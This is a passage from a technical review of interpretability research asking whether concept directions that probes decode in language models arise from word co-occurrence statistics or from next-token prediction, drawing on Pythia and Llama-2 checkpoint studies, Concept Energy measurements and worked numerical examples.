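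The comparison also gives the static vectors an advantage, because Wikipedia's editors have already settled which entity each link refers to, whereas a language model has to work this out from the name. The place names also come from Wikipedia. Barenholtz describes the entity vectors as an existence proof, not a fair competitor. They show that fixed associations can support most of the decoding once someone has identified the entity.

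### Pain and emotion

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg's *The Pain Axis* reports a direction in 25 language models that separates sentences about pain from matched controls, such as sentences about fear. The direction is the average pain sentence minus the average control, after removing the main directions in which the controls vary. Separation is measured by AUC, the probability that a random pain sentence scores higher than a random control, so chance is 0.5. On the main set of 200 sentences, the language models reached 0.91 to 1.00, averaged static vectors 0.85 to 0.88, and the best keyword method 0.73. The static vectors separated pain from intense positive experiences with an AUC of only 0.66 to 0.71, while the language models succeeded in every case.

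Sofroniew and colleagues' emotion study used stories that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote after being told never to name the emotion. Those stories are not public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories, covering 12 emotions, that another model wrote under the same instruction. Static vectors were enough to identify the right emotion in 41% to 51% of stories on new topics, compared with 8% by guessing. Using only the vector of each emotion's name, with no stories to learn from, still gave the right answer in 28% to 33% of cases. Stories that never name an emotion evidently still contain words associated with it, so the instruction does not rule out a lexical explanation.

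### How co-occurrence produces circles, lines and maps

These results leave open why a linear probe should find a coordinate in word statistics at all. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, offer a mathematical answer. Let P(i) be the frequency of word i and P(i, j) the frequency with which words i and j appear near each other. The association between them is

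M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / ½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)) ≈ ln(P(i, j) / P(i)P(j))

The right-hand side is the pointwise mutual information, which is positive when two words appear together more often than expected by chance. Word2Vec-style training approximately finds vectors whose dot products reproduce M, and it keeps the strongest patterns when there are too few dimensions to capture them all.

The key assumption is that the association between two words on a common scale depends only on the distance between them. March and April would then be as strongly associated as September and October. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry and found that it describes months and years in Wikipedia well.

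Suppose each of the four seasons has an association of 1 with itself, 0.5 with each neighbour and 0.2 with the opposite season. After centring, the dot products must be 0.45, −0.05 and −0.35, and these vectors produce them.

| Season | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Third coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 0.63 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Spring | 0 | 0.63 | −0.22 |
| Summer | −0.63 | 0 | 0.22 |
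| Autumn | 0 | −0.63 | −0.22 |

The first two coordinates place the seasons on a circle in the right order, although the calculation does not use a calendar. The third is a smaller wave with a higher frequency. In general, the coordinates are sine and cosine waves along the scale, and if the association fades smoothly with distance, the lowest-frequency waves are the largest. Months therefore form a circle, years form a bent line because they do not repeat in a cycle, and places form a curved sheet.

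A linear probe recovers position by adding up these waves, as in a Fourier series. For evenly spaced points on a loop, cut open at one point so that each has a numerical position, we calculate that the slowest sine wave explains 61% of the variance in position, the five slowest explain 89% and the ten slowest 94%. Karkada and colleagues prove that the squared error falls roughly as 1/r when the probe uses r dimensions on a line, but only as 1/√r on a map. A map therefore needs many more dimensions for the same precision, which may be one reason static vectors produce such a blurred map.

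Karkada and colleagues' word embeddings, trained on 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia, have the predicted shapes. The line of years has kinks at the two world wars, whose years get unusual attention. Hidden states in the language model Gemma 2 2B show similar shapes for months, years and American states. The circle of months also remained when Karkada and colleagues erased all information about which months occur together. The months' associations with the many other seasonal words, such as "ski" and "beach", were enough to restore the order. In a smaller test, ten seasonal words were enough, but number words were not.

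A model could thus learn the order of the months from text that rarely mentions two of them together. In a checkpoint study, the number of sentences stating a fact may therefore be a poor guide to when the fact becomes decodable.

The theory does not account for context. "May" is also a verb, which moves its static vector out of the circle. In Gemma, this distortion persists through all layers if the prompt is only the word "May", but fades from layer to layer if the prompt begins "The month of the year is".

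### The reply from contextual models

Static vectors explain more than half of the R² that Llama-2-7B reaches, but the remaining gap is substantial. Llama-2's extra dimensions do not explain it, since reducing the hidden states to 300 dimensions lowered R² by at most 0.03. Llama-2 was also trained on different and far more text, which could explain part of the gap, and the comparison cannot separate this effect from that of the layers.

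The hardest generalization test gave mixed results. With a whole continent held out, every representation did worse than guessing the average. With one of five blocks of death years held out, the static vectors again scored below zero (−0.11 to −0.27), while Pythia reached 0.11 and Llama-2 reached 0.19. The language models' scores are low, but because they are positive, they suggest that these models encode some information about historical time that static vectors lack.

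Decoding also cannot show whether a model uses the information a probe decodes. Gurnee and Tegmark found a neuron in Llama-2-7B that tracked release dates. When they fixed its activation at different values, the model changed the decade it predicted for a song, a film and a book. Barenholtz accepts that static embeddings have no bearing on such evidence.

Earlier and smaller models did not have this advantage over word statistics. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) found only limited geographic information in language models, though larger models did best. According to Barenholtz, the models in that study predicted city coordinates no better than Word2Vec. The advantage seems to have grown with scale, and Barenholtz tested nothing larger than 7 billion parameters. We conclude that word associations explain most of the coarse map and timeline, but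 that the finer geography in Llama-2 still needs another explanation.

### Static embeddings also come from prediction

Static vectors are also products of training on text, so their success does not count against the claim that prediction creates concept directions. Word2Vec learns by predicting words from their neighbours, or neighbours from words, while GloVe fits co-occurrence counts directly. Zhao and Thrampoulidis cite earlier work showing that the two approaches extract much the same statistics, and they extend the connection to next-token prediction. The model of Jiang and colleagues, which is the main support for the softmax explanation, is also a lookup table with no layers.

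Yao, Hang and Xu (2026), in *Context Staircase*, show how the next-token loss writes these statistics into a transformer's embeddings. Along the direct path from the embedding to the unembedding, the part of the gradient that depends on the correct next tokens changes the embedding e of token a in proportion to

p(a) · Σ p(v | a) · u(v), summed over all tokens v

Here p(a) is the frequency of token a, and p(v | a) is the probability that token v comes next. Each token's embedding therefore moves towards the average unembedding of the tokens that follow it. "Keys" and "lamps" have similar followers, including "are", so training pushes their embeddings in similar directions.

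The word-statistics account mainly conflicts with claims that the layers compute a property from context. If a probe decodes the property from static vectors as well as from a middle layer, the decoding gives no reason to think that the layers computed it. That result would also fit the softmax explanation. The word-statistics account differs from memorization on an untrained network, because random embeddings at step 0 carry no associations between words.

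### Early structure in the embeddings

If word associations account for the decoding, the structure should appear in the embedding layer early in training, since the direct path needs no trained attention. At every checkpoint, probe scores should also change little with depth.

The most direct evidence on timing comes from Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*. They examined the embedding matrices of 153 checkpoints of Pythia-12B and 186 of OLMo-7B. They measured the distances between pairs of words, without fitting probes, and correlated them with human ratings of the words' similarity. In Pythia, this correlation came close to its final value within 10,000 steps, or 7% of training. Correlations with part of speech and verb class peaked around 15% of the way through training and then fell slightly. OLMo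 gave similar results, except that its correlation with part of speech kept rising.

This fits the prediction, but "early" here still means about 21 billion tokens into training. The embeddings kept moving well after 20,000 steps, and rare nouns kept getting closer to their plurals. Outside the 100 most frequent words, the final distances between words still correlated with the distances at random initialization. Part of the final geometry is therefore inherited from the random initialization, although this part reflects chance and not meaning.

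Models seem to learn simpler statistics sooner. Yao and colleagues trained a 0.7-billion-parameter model on 36 billion tokens and followed its 200 most frequent tokens. The similarity between embeddings quickly came to match the similarity between the tokens' next-token distributions. This match peaked near the start of training and then declined to a stable level, while statistics that also involve an earlier word in the context continued to predict the embeddings well. *Context Staircase* attributes this order to very small starting weights, so the order may be less pronounced in models that start with larger ones. In Pythia, *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) found that the unembedding reflects how common each token is from very early steps. It also found that the embedding and unembedding approach their final values along almost the same curve, so the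 embedding does not clearly converge first.

*Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) describes a similar progression in the hidden states of five BERT models. In the first 100,000 of 2 million steps, the hidden states of different tokens moved into separate regions. For most of the remaining training, these regions overlapped more, and the hidden states increasingly reflected two- and three-token sequences.

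A transformer's embeddings receive gradients through attention and the other layers, so late in training they can store regularities that the model needed context to learn. A high score at layer 0 therefore shows that the property can be read without contextual computation, but the model may still have needed that computation to learn it. GloVe avoids this problem because it has no attention or other layers.

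### Change with depth

The evidence fits the second half of the prediction less well. Gurnee and Tegmark's scores rose through the first half of the layers, and in Barenholtz's comparison, R² for latitude rose from 0.53 for Llama-2's averaged embeddings to 0.88 at layer 24. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the error in predicted coordinates was usually lowest near the last layer, though it used non-linear probes and models tuned for geography. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) compared how different models arrange the same words. At every layer, the language models' arrangements were more similar to one another than to those of Word2Vec or GloVe. They were also more similar to one another than when the words appeared in scrambled contexts, and this difference grew with depth.

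A defender of word associations can explain part of this rise. A transformer has no stored vector for "Dallas County", so its early layers must combine several tokens and retrieve what is associated with the whole name. Scores would then climb until the model has identified the entity and stay flat afterwards, much as Gurnee and Tegmark observed. But the defender must then concede that contextual computation is needed, at least for names of several tokens. For single common words, the original prediction still seems reasonable to us, and a fair test should score those words separately.

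All these depth comparisons use finished models. Gurnee and Tegmark suggested looking across checkpoints for the point at which separate features for places combine into a coherent geometry. Because Pythia's data order is public, researchers could run a stricter version of this test by training static embeddings on exactly the text a checkpoint has seen. They could then compare decoding scores on the same names for the static embeddings, the checkpoint's own embeddings and its middle layers. If word associations are enough to explain the decoding, all three scores should rise together. If the middle-layer score rises above the others at some training step while the static score stays flat, the extra decodability must come from something the layers have learned to compute.

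## Whether decodability rises when the next-token loss falls

If next-token prediction creates concept directions, a concept should become easier to decode as the model improves on the predictions that depend on it. The simplest check is to plot a probe's score and the training loss over the same checkpoints. Both curves usually change fastest within the first few thousand steps, but this is weak evidence, because most of the early fall in loss comes from learning which words are common and which words follow each other.

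### Word frequencies first, then word pairs

Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, trained two LSTMs and two transformers and compared their predictions throughout training with unigram frequencies (how often each word occurs overall) and bigram frequencies (how often each word occurs after a given previous word). All four models' predictions first approached the unigram frequencies, then moved away from them towards the bigram frequencies, and finally moved away from those too.

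During the unigram stage, the LSTM got worse at predicting the rare word "lollipop" while its average loss fell. Its predictions moved towards the word's frequency, even though predicting "lollipop" by its frequency does worse than guessing at random.

The average divergence between Chang and Bergen's bigram and unigram tables is 3.86 bits, or 2.7 nats. A model that moves from unigram to bigram predictions lowers its loss by about that much per token, provided that word pairs are as frequent in new text as in the training corpus. This is nearly 400 times the 0.007 nats per token by which a model could lower its loss by choosing correctly between "is" and "are", if that choice comes up once per hundred tokens.

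The same stages appear in the text that models write. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained five transformers of 124 million parameters. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens in their output were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of the completions contained the phrase "of the first". Around then, the models' predictions were closest to single-word frequencies. They later came closest to predictions based on counts of two-, three-, four- and five-word sequences, in that order.

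Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found this order in 1,418 checkpoints, including those of Pythia and two non-transformer architectures. They predicted each model's log-probabilities for words in ordinary sentences from three quantities: the word's frequency, its probability given the previous four words, and the similarity of its static embedding to those of the context. Together these explained 86% to 98% of the variance when the influence of frequency peaked, and at least half at all but the earliest steps.

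The stages arrive after different amounts of text in different models. Chang and colleagues' models most resembled a unigram table after about 33 million tokens. Wang and colleagues found that Pythia-1B came closest to one at step 128, or 268 million tokens, and Pythia-410M at step 256. The step or token count at which a stage begins in one model is therefore a poor guide to when it begins in another.

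Concepts may still play a part in the early fall in loss. "Keys are" is much more common than "keys is", so grammatical number could become decodable while a model is learning word pairs. But the average loss looks much the same whether the model has learned this regularity or only that "the" often follows "of".

### Many things change in the same steps

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) followed a transformer whose predictions came closest to a bigram table at around step 900. Between steps 900 and 6,500, information about word position became important to its predictions, it improved greatly on common three- and four-word sequences, and the attention heads that would later copy repeated sequences began to work together. A probe score that rose during these steps would coincide with all of these changes.

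Correlating decodability with the next-token loss across checkpoints reveals little about whether the two are linked. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave Pythia models short lists that assign a task to each of several names, then asked for the task of one name. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the accuracy of a probe on a middle layer rose from each checkpoint to the next across seven checkpoints, so its rank correlation with training step is exactly 1 (p = 0.0004). If the loss also fell from each checkpoint to the next, its rank correlation with accuracy would be exactly −1, but any other quantity that rose or fell steadily during training would have an equally strong correlation. The test establishes that accuracy rose but gives no information about the cause.

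A model's loss on some kinds of text can rise even while its training loss falls steadily. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) tested Pythia checkpoints on artificial text drawn from unigram and bigram tables. The loss on this text fell at first, rose as the models moved beyond these simple statistics, and fell again when they learned to adapt to the text in their context.

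### Loss on the tokens that depend on the concept

The loss on verbs that must agree with their subject is a better match for a number probe than the average loss, but most of it can still concern something else. After "The keys to the cabinet", the loss on "are" splits into two parts:

−ln p(are) = −ln(p(are) + p(is)) − ln(p(are) / (p(are) + p(is)))

The part before the second minus sign is the loss from predicting that either form comes next, and we can call the rest the number loss. The number loss depends only on the log-odds of "are" against "is", and it equals ln 2, or about 0.69, when the model gives the two forms equal probability. Suppose a model gives these probabilities at three checkpoints.

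| Checkpoint | p(are) | p(is) | Loss on "are" | Either form | Number loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 3.91 | 0.69 |
| Middle | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.90 | 1.20 | 0.69 |
| Late | 0.24 | 0.06 | 1.43 | 1.20 | 0.22 |

The loss on "are" falls by 3.18 in total, but 85% of that comes from learning that a form of "be" is likely. The model does not get better at predicting grammatical number until after the middle checkpoint. If a probe's score for number rose between the early and middle checkpoints, the falling loss on "are" would seem to explain the rise, even though the part of the loss due to number had not fallen.

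Word frequencies can also distort the number loss. If "is" is twice as common as "are", a model in the unigram stage gives "is" two thirds of their combined probability after every subject. The number loss is then 0.41 after singular subjects and 1.10 after plural ones. In text where two thirds of the subjects are singular, the average is 0.64, which is below 0.69 even though the model's prediction doesn't depend on the subject. With equally many singular and plural subjects, the average is 0.75. A balanced test is safer because a preference based on frequency alone can only raise its average loss.

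Selecting tokens can fail to separate skills when one prediction draws on several of them. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, studied a small transformer that adds three-digit numbers. They grouped output digits whose loss fell at similar times. The groups largely matched the position of the digit, but none isolated carrying, since digits that required carrying a 1 made up at most 51% of any group.

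They then divided each change in loss by the direction in which the weights had moved. To a first approximation, the part due to a direction b is

(b · gradient of the example's loss) × (b · change in the weights)

Kangaslahti and colleagues added a correction for curvature and chose directions along which the loss curves sharply. Grouping digits by these partial losses produced a group in which 97% of the digits required a carry. About a third of the new groups also improved suddenly after the ordinary loss had levelled off, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss did. A three-layer model trained on Wikipedia gave similar results for some grammatical patterns, though people chose the final labels for those groups after seeing them. The method needs frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation, and nobody has shown it works on a large model.

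For subject number, the split into verb and number loss is much simpler and removes the largest confound. A more convincing test than either method would be to train a model twice on the same text, once normally and once without the loss at verbs that agree with a subject. If number became equally decodable in both models, the pressure to predict agreeing verbs could not be the main cause of its decodability. Pronouns such as "they" also depend on number, so the second run would have to omit the loss at those too.

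### How to date an onset

To compare a probe curve with a loss curve, researchers often reduce each to a date. Wang and colleagues use the steepest rise per unit of log time. For a score M at successive checkpoints t(1), t(2) and so on, they find the interval with the largest value of

(M(t(i+1)) − M(t(i))) / (ln t(i+1) − ln t(i))

and date the onset to the interval's midpoint in log time, √(t(i) · t(i+1)). Log time suits checkpoints that double in spacing. Per ordinary step, a rise between steps 64,000 and 128,000 would count for only 1/500 as much as an equal rise between steps 128 and 256.

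A threshold rule instead picks the step at which the score has moved a given fraction of the way from its baseline to its best value. Chang and Bergen used this kind of rule to date when a model learned each word, setting the threshold halfway between random guessing and the model's best result on that word.

We can apply both rules to an invented probe curve.

| Step | Accuracy | Rise per unit of log time since the previous checkpoint |
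|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.60 | – |
| 64 | 0.61 | 0.014 |
| 128 | 0.64 | 0.043 |
| 256 | 0.74 | 0.144 |
| 512 | 0.78 | 0.058 |
| 1,024 | 0.82 | 0.058 |
| 2,048 | 0.86 | 0.058 |
| 4,096 | 0.90 | 0.058 |

The curve rises most steeply between steps 128 and 256, which puts the onset at their geometric mean, step 181. If the onset is instead the point where the curve is halfway from 0.60 to 0.90, it comes at about step 304. A 90% threshold moves it to about step 2,435. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough by its greatest acceleration, which marks the start of a jump. Applied to consecutive checkpoints, that rule gives step 128.

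The threshold date also depends on the endpoints. If training continued until accuracy reached 0.96, the halfway date would move from step 304 to step 512, even though the early curve would be unchanged. If the baseline were chance accuracy of 0.50 instead of the curve's starting value of 0.60, the halfway date would move to step 194. The steepest-rise date would stay at step 181 in both cases, but it depends on a single interval, so an unusually low or high score at one checkpoint can shift it.

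Researchers often fit a smooth curve first to reduce noise, but the fit can also be misleading. Chang and Bergen considered using the midpoint of an S-shaped curve to estimate when a model learns a word. For the word "for", the midpoint was at about a four-billionth of the first step, because the data covered only the tail end of the fitted curve.

Because many rules are defensible, a claim that one event precedes another is more credible if it holds under more than one of them. The gap between the events should also be large compared with the spacing of the checkpoints.

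### Concept Energy

Wang and colleagues examined the link between the loss and individual concepts more directly than any comparison of dates could. They measured how sensitive the next-token loss is to the directions a probe uses. They covered every layer of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B at 19 checkpoints, from step 1 to step 143,000, and 12 concepts:

- five word statistics, which are the log-probability of a token alone, after one previous token and after two, and two measures of how strongly the token is associated with those before it;
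- four syntactic properties, which are part of speech, grammatical relation, distance to the word it depends on, and depth in the sentence's tree;
- three semantic properties, which are the type of a named entity and broad classes of nouns and verbs, such as "person" or "motion".

They trained a linear probe for each concept, layer and checkpoint. A probe with C classes defines a subspace of C − 1 directions, and a regression probe defines a single direction.

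They then ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through the model and calculated the gradient g of the loss with respect to the hidden state, at up to eight positions per passage. The gradient points in the direction in which a small change to the hidden state would raise the loss fastest. Averaging the product of each gradient with itself gives a matrix, the average gradient outer product:

G = average of g gᵀ

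If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the concept's subspace, the share of the squared gradient inside it is

π = trace(Uᵀ G U) / trace(G)

A random subspace with k of the d dimensions has an expected share of k/d. Wang and colleagues therefore define optimization engagement as

OE = log₂(π / (k/d))

The directions a probe uses to memorize words may also attract large gradients. To remove this effect, they subtracted the engagement of a probe trained on a control task:

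Concept Energy = OE(real task) − OE(control task)

For part of speech in Pythia-410M, k is 15 and d is 1,024, so a random subspace would contain 1.5% of the squared gradient. If the real probe's subspace contains 2.9% and the control probe's contains 2.1%, the engagement scores are about 1 and 0.5, and the Concept Energy is about 0.5. When both probes have the same number of directions, k/d cancels, and Concept Energy is the logarithm of the ratio of their shares.

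A simple case at the last layer shows why the energy might rise and then fall. If "are" and "is" are the only candidates and "are" is correct, the gradient is

g = −p(is) · (u(are) − u(is))

The gradient lies exactly along the log-odds direction and shrinks as the model assigns less probability to the wrong form. Concept Energy for grammatical number could therefore fall because the model has largely learned to predict the right form, even while a probe still decodes number perfectly.

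### Results for the twelve concepts

In the first 32 steps, Concept Energy was close to zero. It was positive in 59% of the measurements for Pythia-1B and 55% for Pythia-410M, while a measure unrelated to the concepts should be positive in about 50%. From step 64 onwards, the figures were 90% and 87%. The energies for a token's frequency and for its probability given the previous token started rising earlier, at step 16.

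The early averages include some odd values. For named entities, all early measurements were positive in Pythia-1B, but only 26% were in Pythia-410M. For part of speech, 24% were positive in Pythia-1B and 80% in Pythia-410M. We suspect these are chance offsets from the initialization, which can persist across several checkpoints because the weights barely change in the first few steps.

The table gives the results for Pythia-410M. "Lead" is the step at which selectivity rises most steeply divided by the step at which Concept Energy first clearly peaks, after combining the layers.

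| Concept | Median Concept Energy from step 64 | Lead | Layers with more than one peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token frequency | 1.01 | 2.9 | 75% |
| Probability after one token | 0.46 | 54 | 79% |
| Association with one token | 0.34 | 6.8 | 21% |
| Probability after two tokens | 0.30 | 5.1 | 54% |
| Association with two tokens | 0.11 | 2.5 | 58% |
| Part of speech | 0.38 | 1.0 | 0% |
| Grammatical relation | 0.18 | 1.5 | 8% |
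| Dependency distance | 0.16 | 6.7 | 50% |
| Dependency depth | 0.08 | 3.2 | 75% |
| Named entity | 0.34 | 1.8 | 42% |
| Noun class | 0.20 | 1.8 | 21% |
| Verb class | 0.10 | 59 | 54% |

Most of these energies are modest. A value of 0.38 means that the part-of-speech subspace has 30% more of the squared gradient than its control, and a value of 0.08 means 6% more. The effect is consistent, but the loss is not extremely sensitive to most of these concepts.

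The energy peak came before the steepest rise in decodability for 11 of the 12 concepts in Pythia-410M and 9 in Pythia-1B. Wang and colleagues count two events as simultaneous if their times in training differ by less than a factor of √2, which is half a checkpoint interval. By this rule, the two events coincided for part of speech in Pythia-410M, while in Pythia-1B the energy peak for part of speech came slightly after the steepest rise in decodability.

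### How firm the order is

The order depends heavily on which point we use to date the energy. Wang and colleagues compared the first clear peak with the highest value and with the point at which half of the total positive energy has accumulated over log time.

| Date of the energy event | Pythia-410M: earlier / same / later | Pythia-1B: earlier / same / later |
|---|---|---|
| First clear peak | 11 / 1 / 0 | 9 / 2 / 1 |
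| Highest value | 8 / 2 / 2 | 7 / 3 / 2 |
| Half of the total energy | 4 / 5 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 3 |

The halfway date tends to be late, because energy often stays positive until the end of training. The first peak has the opposite bias, because about 45% of the layers' curves have more than one peak and choosing the earliest gives an early date. Consistent with this, the leads in the table above tend to be longer for concepts with more multi-peaked layers. The rank correlation is about 0.6 by our calculation, although 12 concepts are too few to confirm the pattern. Part of speech is the only concept with a single peak in every layer of both models, and it shows no lead.

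Combining the layers can produce misleading dates too. In Pythia-1B, the decodability of token frequency rose fastest between steps 32 and 64 in five layers and between steps 512 and 1,000 in eight others. The combined date falls between these two intervals, when at most one layer had its fastest rise.

The result held up better under other checks. Wang and colleagues fitted separate part-of-speech probes on two halves of the data, using one half to measure energy and the other to measure decodability, and the two events still coincided. When they used raw probe scores instead of selectivity, the energy peak came first for 10 of the 12 concepts in each model. The raw scores matter for dependency distance and depth, whose selectivity was negative at every checkpoint because the probes decoded word identity more accurately than the real labels. Selectivity still rose for both concepts, so the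 steepest-rise rule gives each a date, but Wang and colleagues advise treating these dates with caution.

We put little weight on the precise order. If sensitivity to a concept drives learning, decodability should rise fastest when that sensitivity is greatest, so the two happening together fits the idea at least as well as sensitivity peaking long before decodability rises. The more robust finding is that the gradients favour the probes' directions from around step 64, while most of these concepts are becoming more decodable.

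Gradient alignment also does not establish that the model uses a concept causally, as Wang and colleagues stress. A probe's subspace can include directions for features that only correlate with the concept, and the loss may be sensitive to those directions. A gradient and its opposite also contribute equally to G, so Concept Energy cannot distinguish pressure to strengthen a concept from pressure to weaken it. Training changes hidden states only indirectly, by updating weights, so a large gradient at a hidden state may not lead to a matching change in it.

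### Subject-verb agreement

Wang and colleagues trained a probe on Pythia-410M to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. They also measured agreement in the model's output with BLiMP, a benchmark that checks whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. BLiMP accuracy is the nearest available substitute for the number loss, although it ignores how strongly the model prefers the right form.

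| Event | Step |
|---|---|
| Steepest rise in decodability | 297 |
| First clear peak in Concept Energy | 357 |
| Steepest rise in agreement accuracy | 1,414 |

The dates for decodability and energy are close enough to count as the same. The model's accuracy on predictions that depend on number rose fastest about two checkpoint intervals later, between steps 1,000 and 2,000. On this evidence, decodability and accuracy did not rise at the same time.

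The choice of sentences may exaggerate the gap. Each sentence had one to four nouns of the opposite number between the subject and the verb, like "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet", so a singular noun just before the verb is a good sign that the verb will be plural. A classifier that saw only the last word was right 84.7% of the time, while always giving the more common answer was right 66.9% of the time. The probe could use the same shortcut without any information about the subject. Control labels tied to the last word show how well a probe can memorize individual words, but they do not rule out that it uses a general rule such as "singular noun, plural verb".

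By about step 1,000, the probe clearly beat the last-word classifier, and the probe's accuracy had reached 93%. This step is much closer to when the model's own accuracy rose. Step 297 may partly reflect when the number of the nearest noun became decodable. BLiMP also uses different sentences from the probe, which could account for some of the remaining gap. Using the same sentences for both, with intervening nouns that match the subject in number half the time, would remove both problems.

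### Word frequency after the unigram stage

Token frequency is the clearest case of decodability not following the model's output. After step 256 in Pythia-410M and step 128 in Pythia-1B, the models' predictions became less like the unigram table. Yet a probe could still read a token's frequency from the hidden states. At the end of training, it explained 89% of the variance in log-frequency for tokens it had not seen, so memorization cannot account for the score. Decodability should have fallen if it depended only on how closely the output resembles a unigram table.

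There is a reason for a model to keep this information. The log-probability of a token after another is its overall log-probability plus a term for the association between the two:

ln p(b | a) = ln p(b) + ln(p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)))

A model can therefore learn word pairs without needing to discard the word frequencies it has already learned. Michaelov and colleagues found that, throughout training, language models gave common words more probability than the statistics of five-word sequences would justify.

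The comparison is a little indirect, because the probe reads the frequency of the token the model has just processed, while the output concerns the next token. Still, it suggests that a flat probe curve should not be read as the end of learning. Concept Energy for frequency often rose again late in training, and in 19 of Pythia-410M's 24 layers it peaked after the steepest rise in decodability. The loss remained sensitive to these directions long after decodability had nearly stopped improving.

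### Prediction loss without a special role for log-odds

The energies are near zero at the start of training and mostly positive afterwards, which is difficult to explain if training only preserves what a random network already contained. A probe can find a usable subspace at step 1, but the loss is no more sensitive to it than to the subspace of a probe for random labels. By the time most concepts become more decodable, the loss is more sensitive to the concept probe's subspace than to the random-label one. We take this as reasonable evidence that the next-token loss is involved in forming the directions that probes use.

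The Concept Energy result is not evidence for the log-odds geometry in Jiang and colleagues' theorems. Concept Energy does not measure whether the direction for number aligns with u(are) − u(is), or whether different word pairs share a direction. Its formula works for any loss with a gradient, including squared error. In the middle layers, the gradient has passed back through all the later non-linear layers, so it need not resemble the difference between any two unembedding vectors. Word statistics could produce the same pattern, because training on next-token loss also encodes them in the embeddings.

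Ravulapalli and Chadha's results suggest that the directions to which the output is most sensitive may contain only part of what a probe can read. In their naming task, they found the main directions along which a change in a middle layer would favour the correct answer, and limited a probe to them. The gap between this probe and an unrestricted one widened during training in all five Pythia sizes they analysed, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The evidence comes mainly from the three largest models, because in the two smallest even the unrestricted probe did little or no better than guessing among the listed tasks.

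This is compatible with positive Concept Energy, because a subspace can have 30% more of the squared gradient than its control while most of the gradient lies elsewhere. But this also makes it harder to argue that the pressure to predict the next token accounts for everything a probe finds in the middle layers.

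## Whether hidden states or the output layer develop first

According to Wang and colleagues' timeline, subject number became decodable in Pythia-410M well before the model got better at choosing the verb form. That choice depends on the hidden state and on the unembedding vectors of the two verb forms. Training changes both, so either could cause the delay.

The order matters for the softmax explanation, which starts from the log-odds. Under this explanation, training should separate plural from singular contexts along differences between unembedding rows, such as u(are) − u(is). If the unembedding develops first, hidden states could align with directions already in its rows. If hidden states separate by number while u(are) − u(is) still has little to do with number, either something else shaped them or the two developed together from random initialization. He and colleagues measured hidden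 states and the unembedding separately, mainly in Pythia.

### Three parts of a change in log-odds

Write δ for u(are) − u(is). Between two checkpoints, the log-odds δ · h change by

δ · Δh + Δδ · h + Δδ · Δh

The first term comes from the hidden state, the second comes from the unembedding, and the third arises only when both change. Suppose that during part of training, the hidden state after a plural subject moves from (1, 1) to (1, 3), the state after a singular subject moves from (1, −1) to (1, −3), and δ moves from (−0.5, 0.2) to (−0.5, 1).

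| Hidden state | Unembedding | Log-odds of "are", plural subject | Log-odds of "are", singular subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Early | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| Late | Early | 0.1 | −1.1 |
| Early | Late | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Late | Late | 2.5 | −3.5 |

The log-odds rise by 2.8 after plural subjects. The hidden state accounts for 0.4 of this, the unembedding for 0.8 and the joint term for 1.6, so more than half of the improvement can't be attributed to either the hidden state or the unembedding alone.

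The third row is an unembedding swap, the main tool He and colleagues use. They keep a hidden state fixed and compute the logits with another checkpoint's unembedding. At step 1,000, for example, Pythia-1B gives "is" a higher logit than "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". With the final checkpoint's unembedding, the same hidden state gives "are" the higher logit. A swap isolates the second term but does not measure the joint term.

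The first row of the table shows that a probe can score higher than the model's output. The second coordinate of the hidden state gives the subject's number perfectly, so a probe would score 100%, but the model gives "is" the higher logit after every subject and scores 50%.

### Subject number at step 512

He and colleagues wrote 320 prompts like "The keys to the cabinet" by combining the singular and plural forms of 20 nouns with eight phrases such as "near the wall". The same phrases follow singular and plural subjects, so a probe can't infer the subject's number from the last word. This removes the shortcut available to Wang and colleagues' probe. A second set has 2,000 prompts such as "The judge by the street", in which the second noun is sometimes plural.

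The probe reads the final hidden state at the last word. Its test nouns never occur in its training data, in either form. The output counts as correct if the right verb form has a higher logit than the wrong one. He and colleagues also scored the same hidden states with the unembeddings of other intermediate checkpoints and selected the best.

| Model and prompts | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Output, step 512 | Best swap, step 512 | Output, step 2,000 |
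|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, first set | 45% | 97% | 50% | 49% | 100% |
| Pythia-1B, second set | 53% | 98% | 48% | 48% | 93% |
| Pythia-6.9B, first set | 60% | 93% | 50% | 49% | 100% |
| Pythia-6.9B, second set | 43% | 95% | 49% | 48% | 90% |
| Pythia-6.9B, "herself" or "himself" | 60% | 63% | 48% | 48% | 90% |

At step 512, a probe could decode subject number almost perfectly while the output was at chance. The probe scored close to chance at step 0, so this information did not come from the untrained network. For the first set in Pythia-6.9B, He and colleagues also trained classifiers on the words of the prompt alone and on random numbers in place of hidden states, and both stayed near chance.

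The lag is short in absolute terms. The output had improved by step 1,000, the next public checkpoint after step 512, but the improvement could have come at any point between the two. Not every concept shows a lag. In the last row, where the model has to choose a pronoun that matches a name such as "Katherine", the probe and the output improved together.

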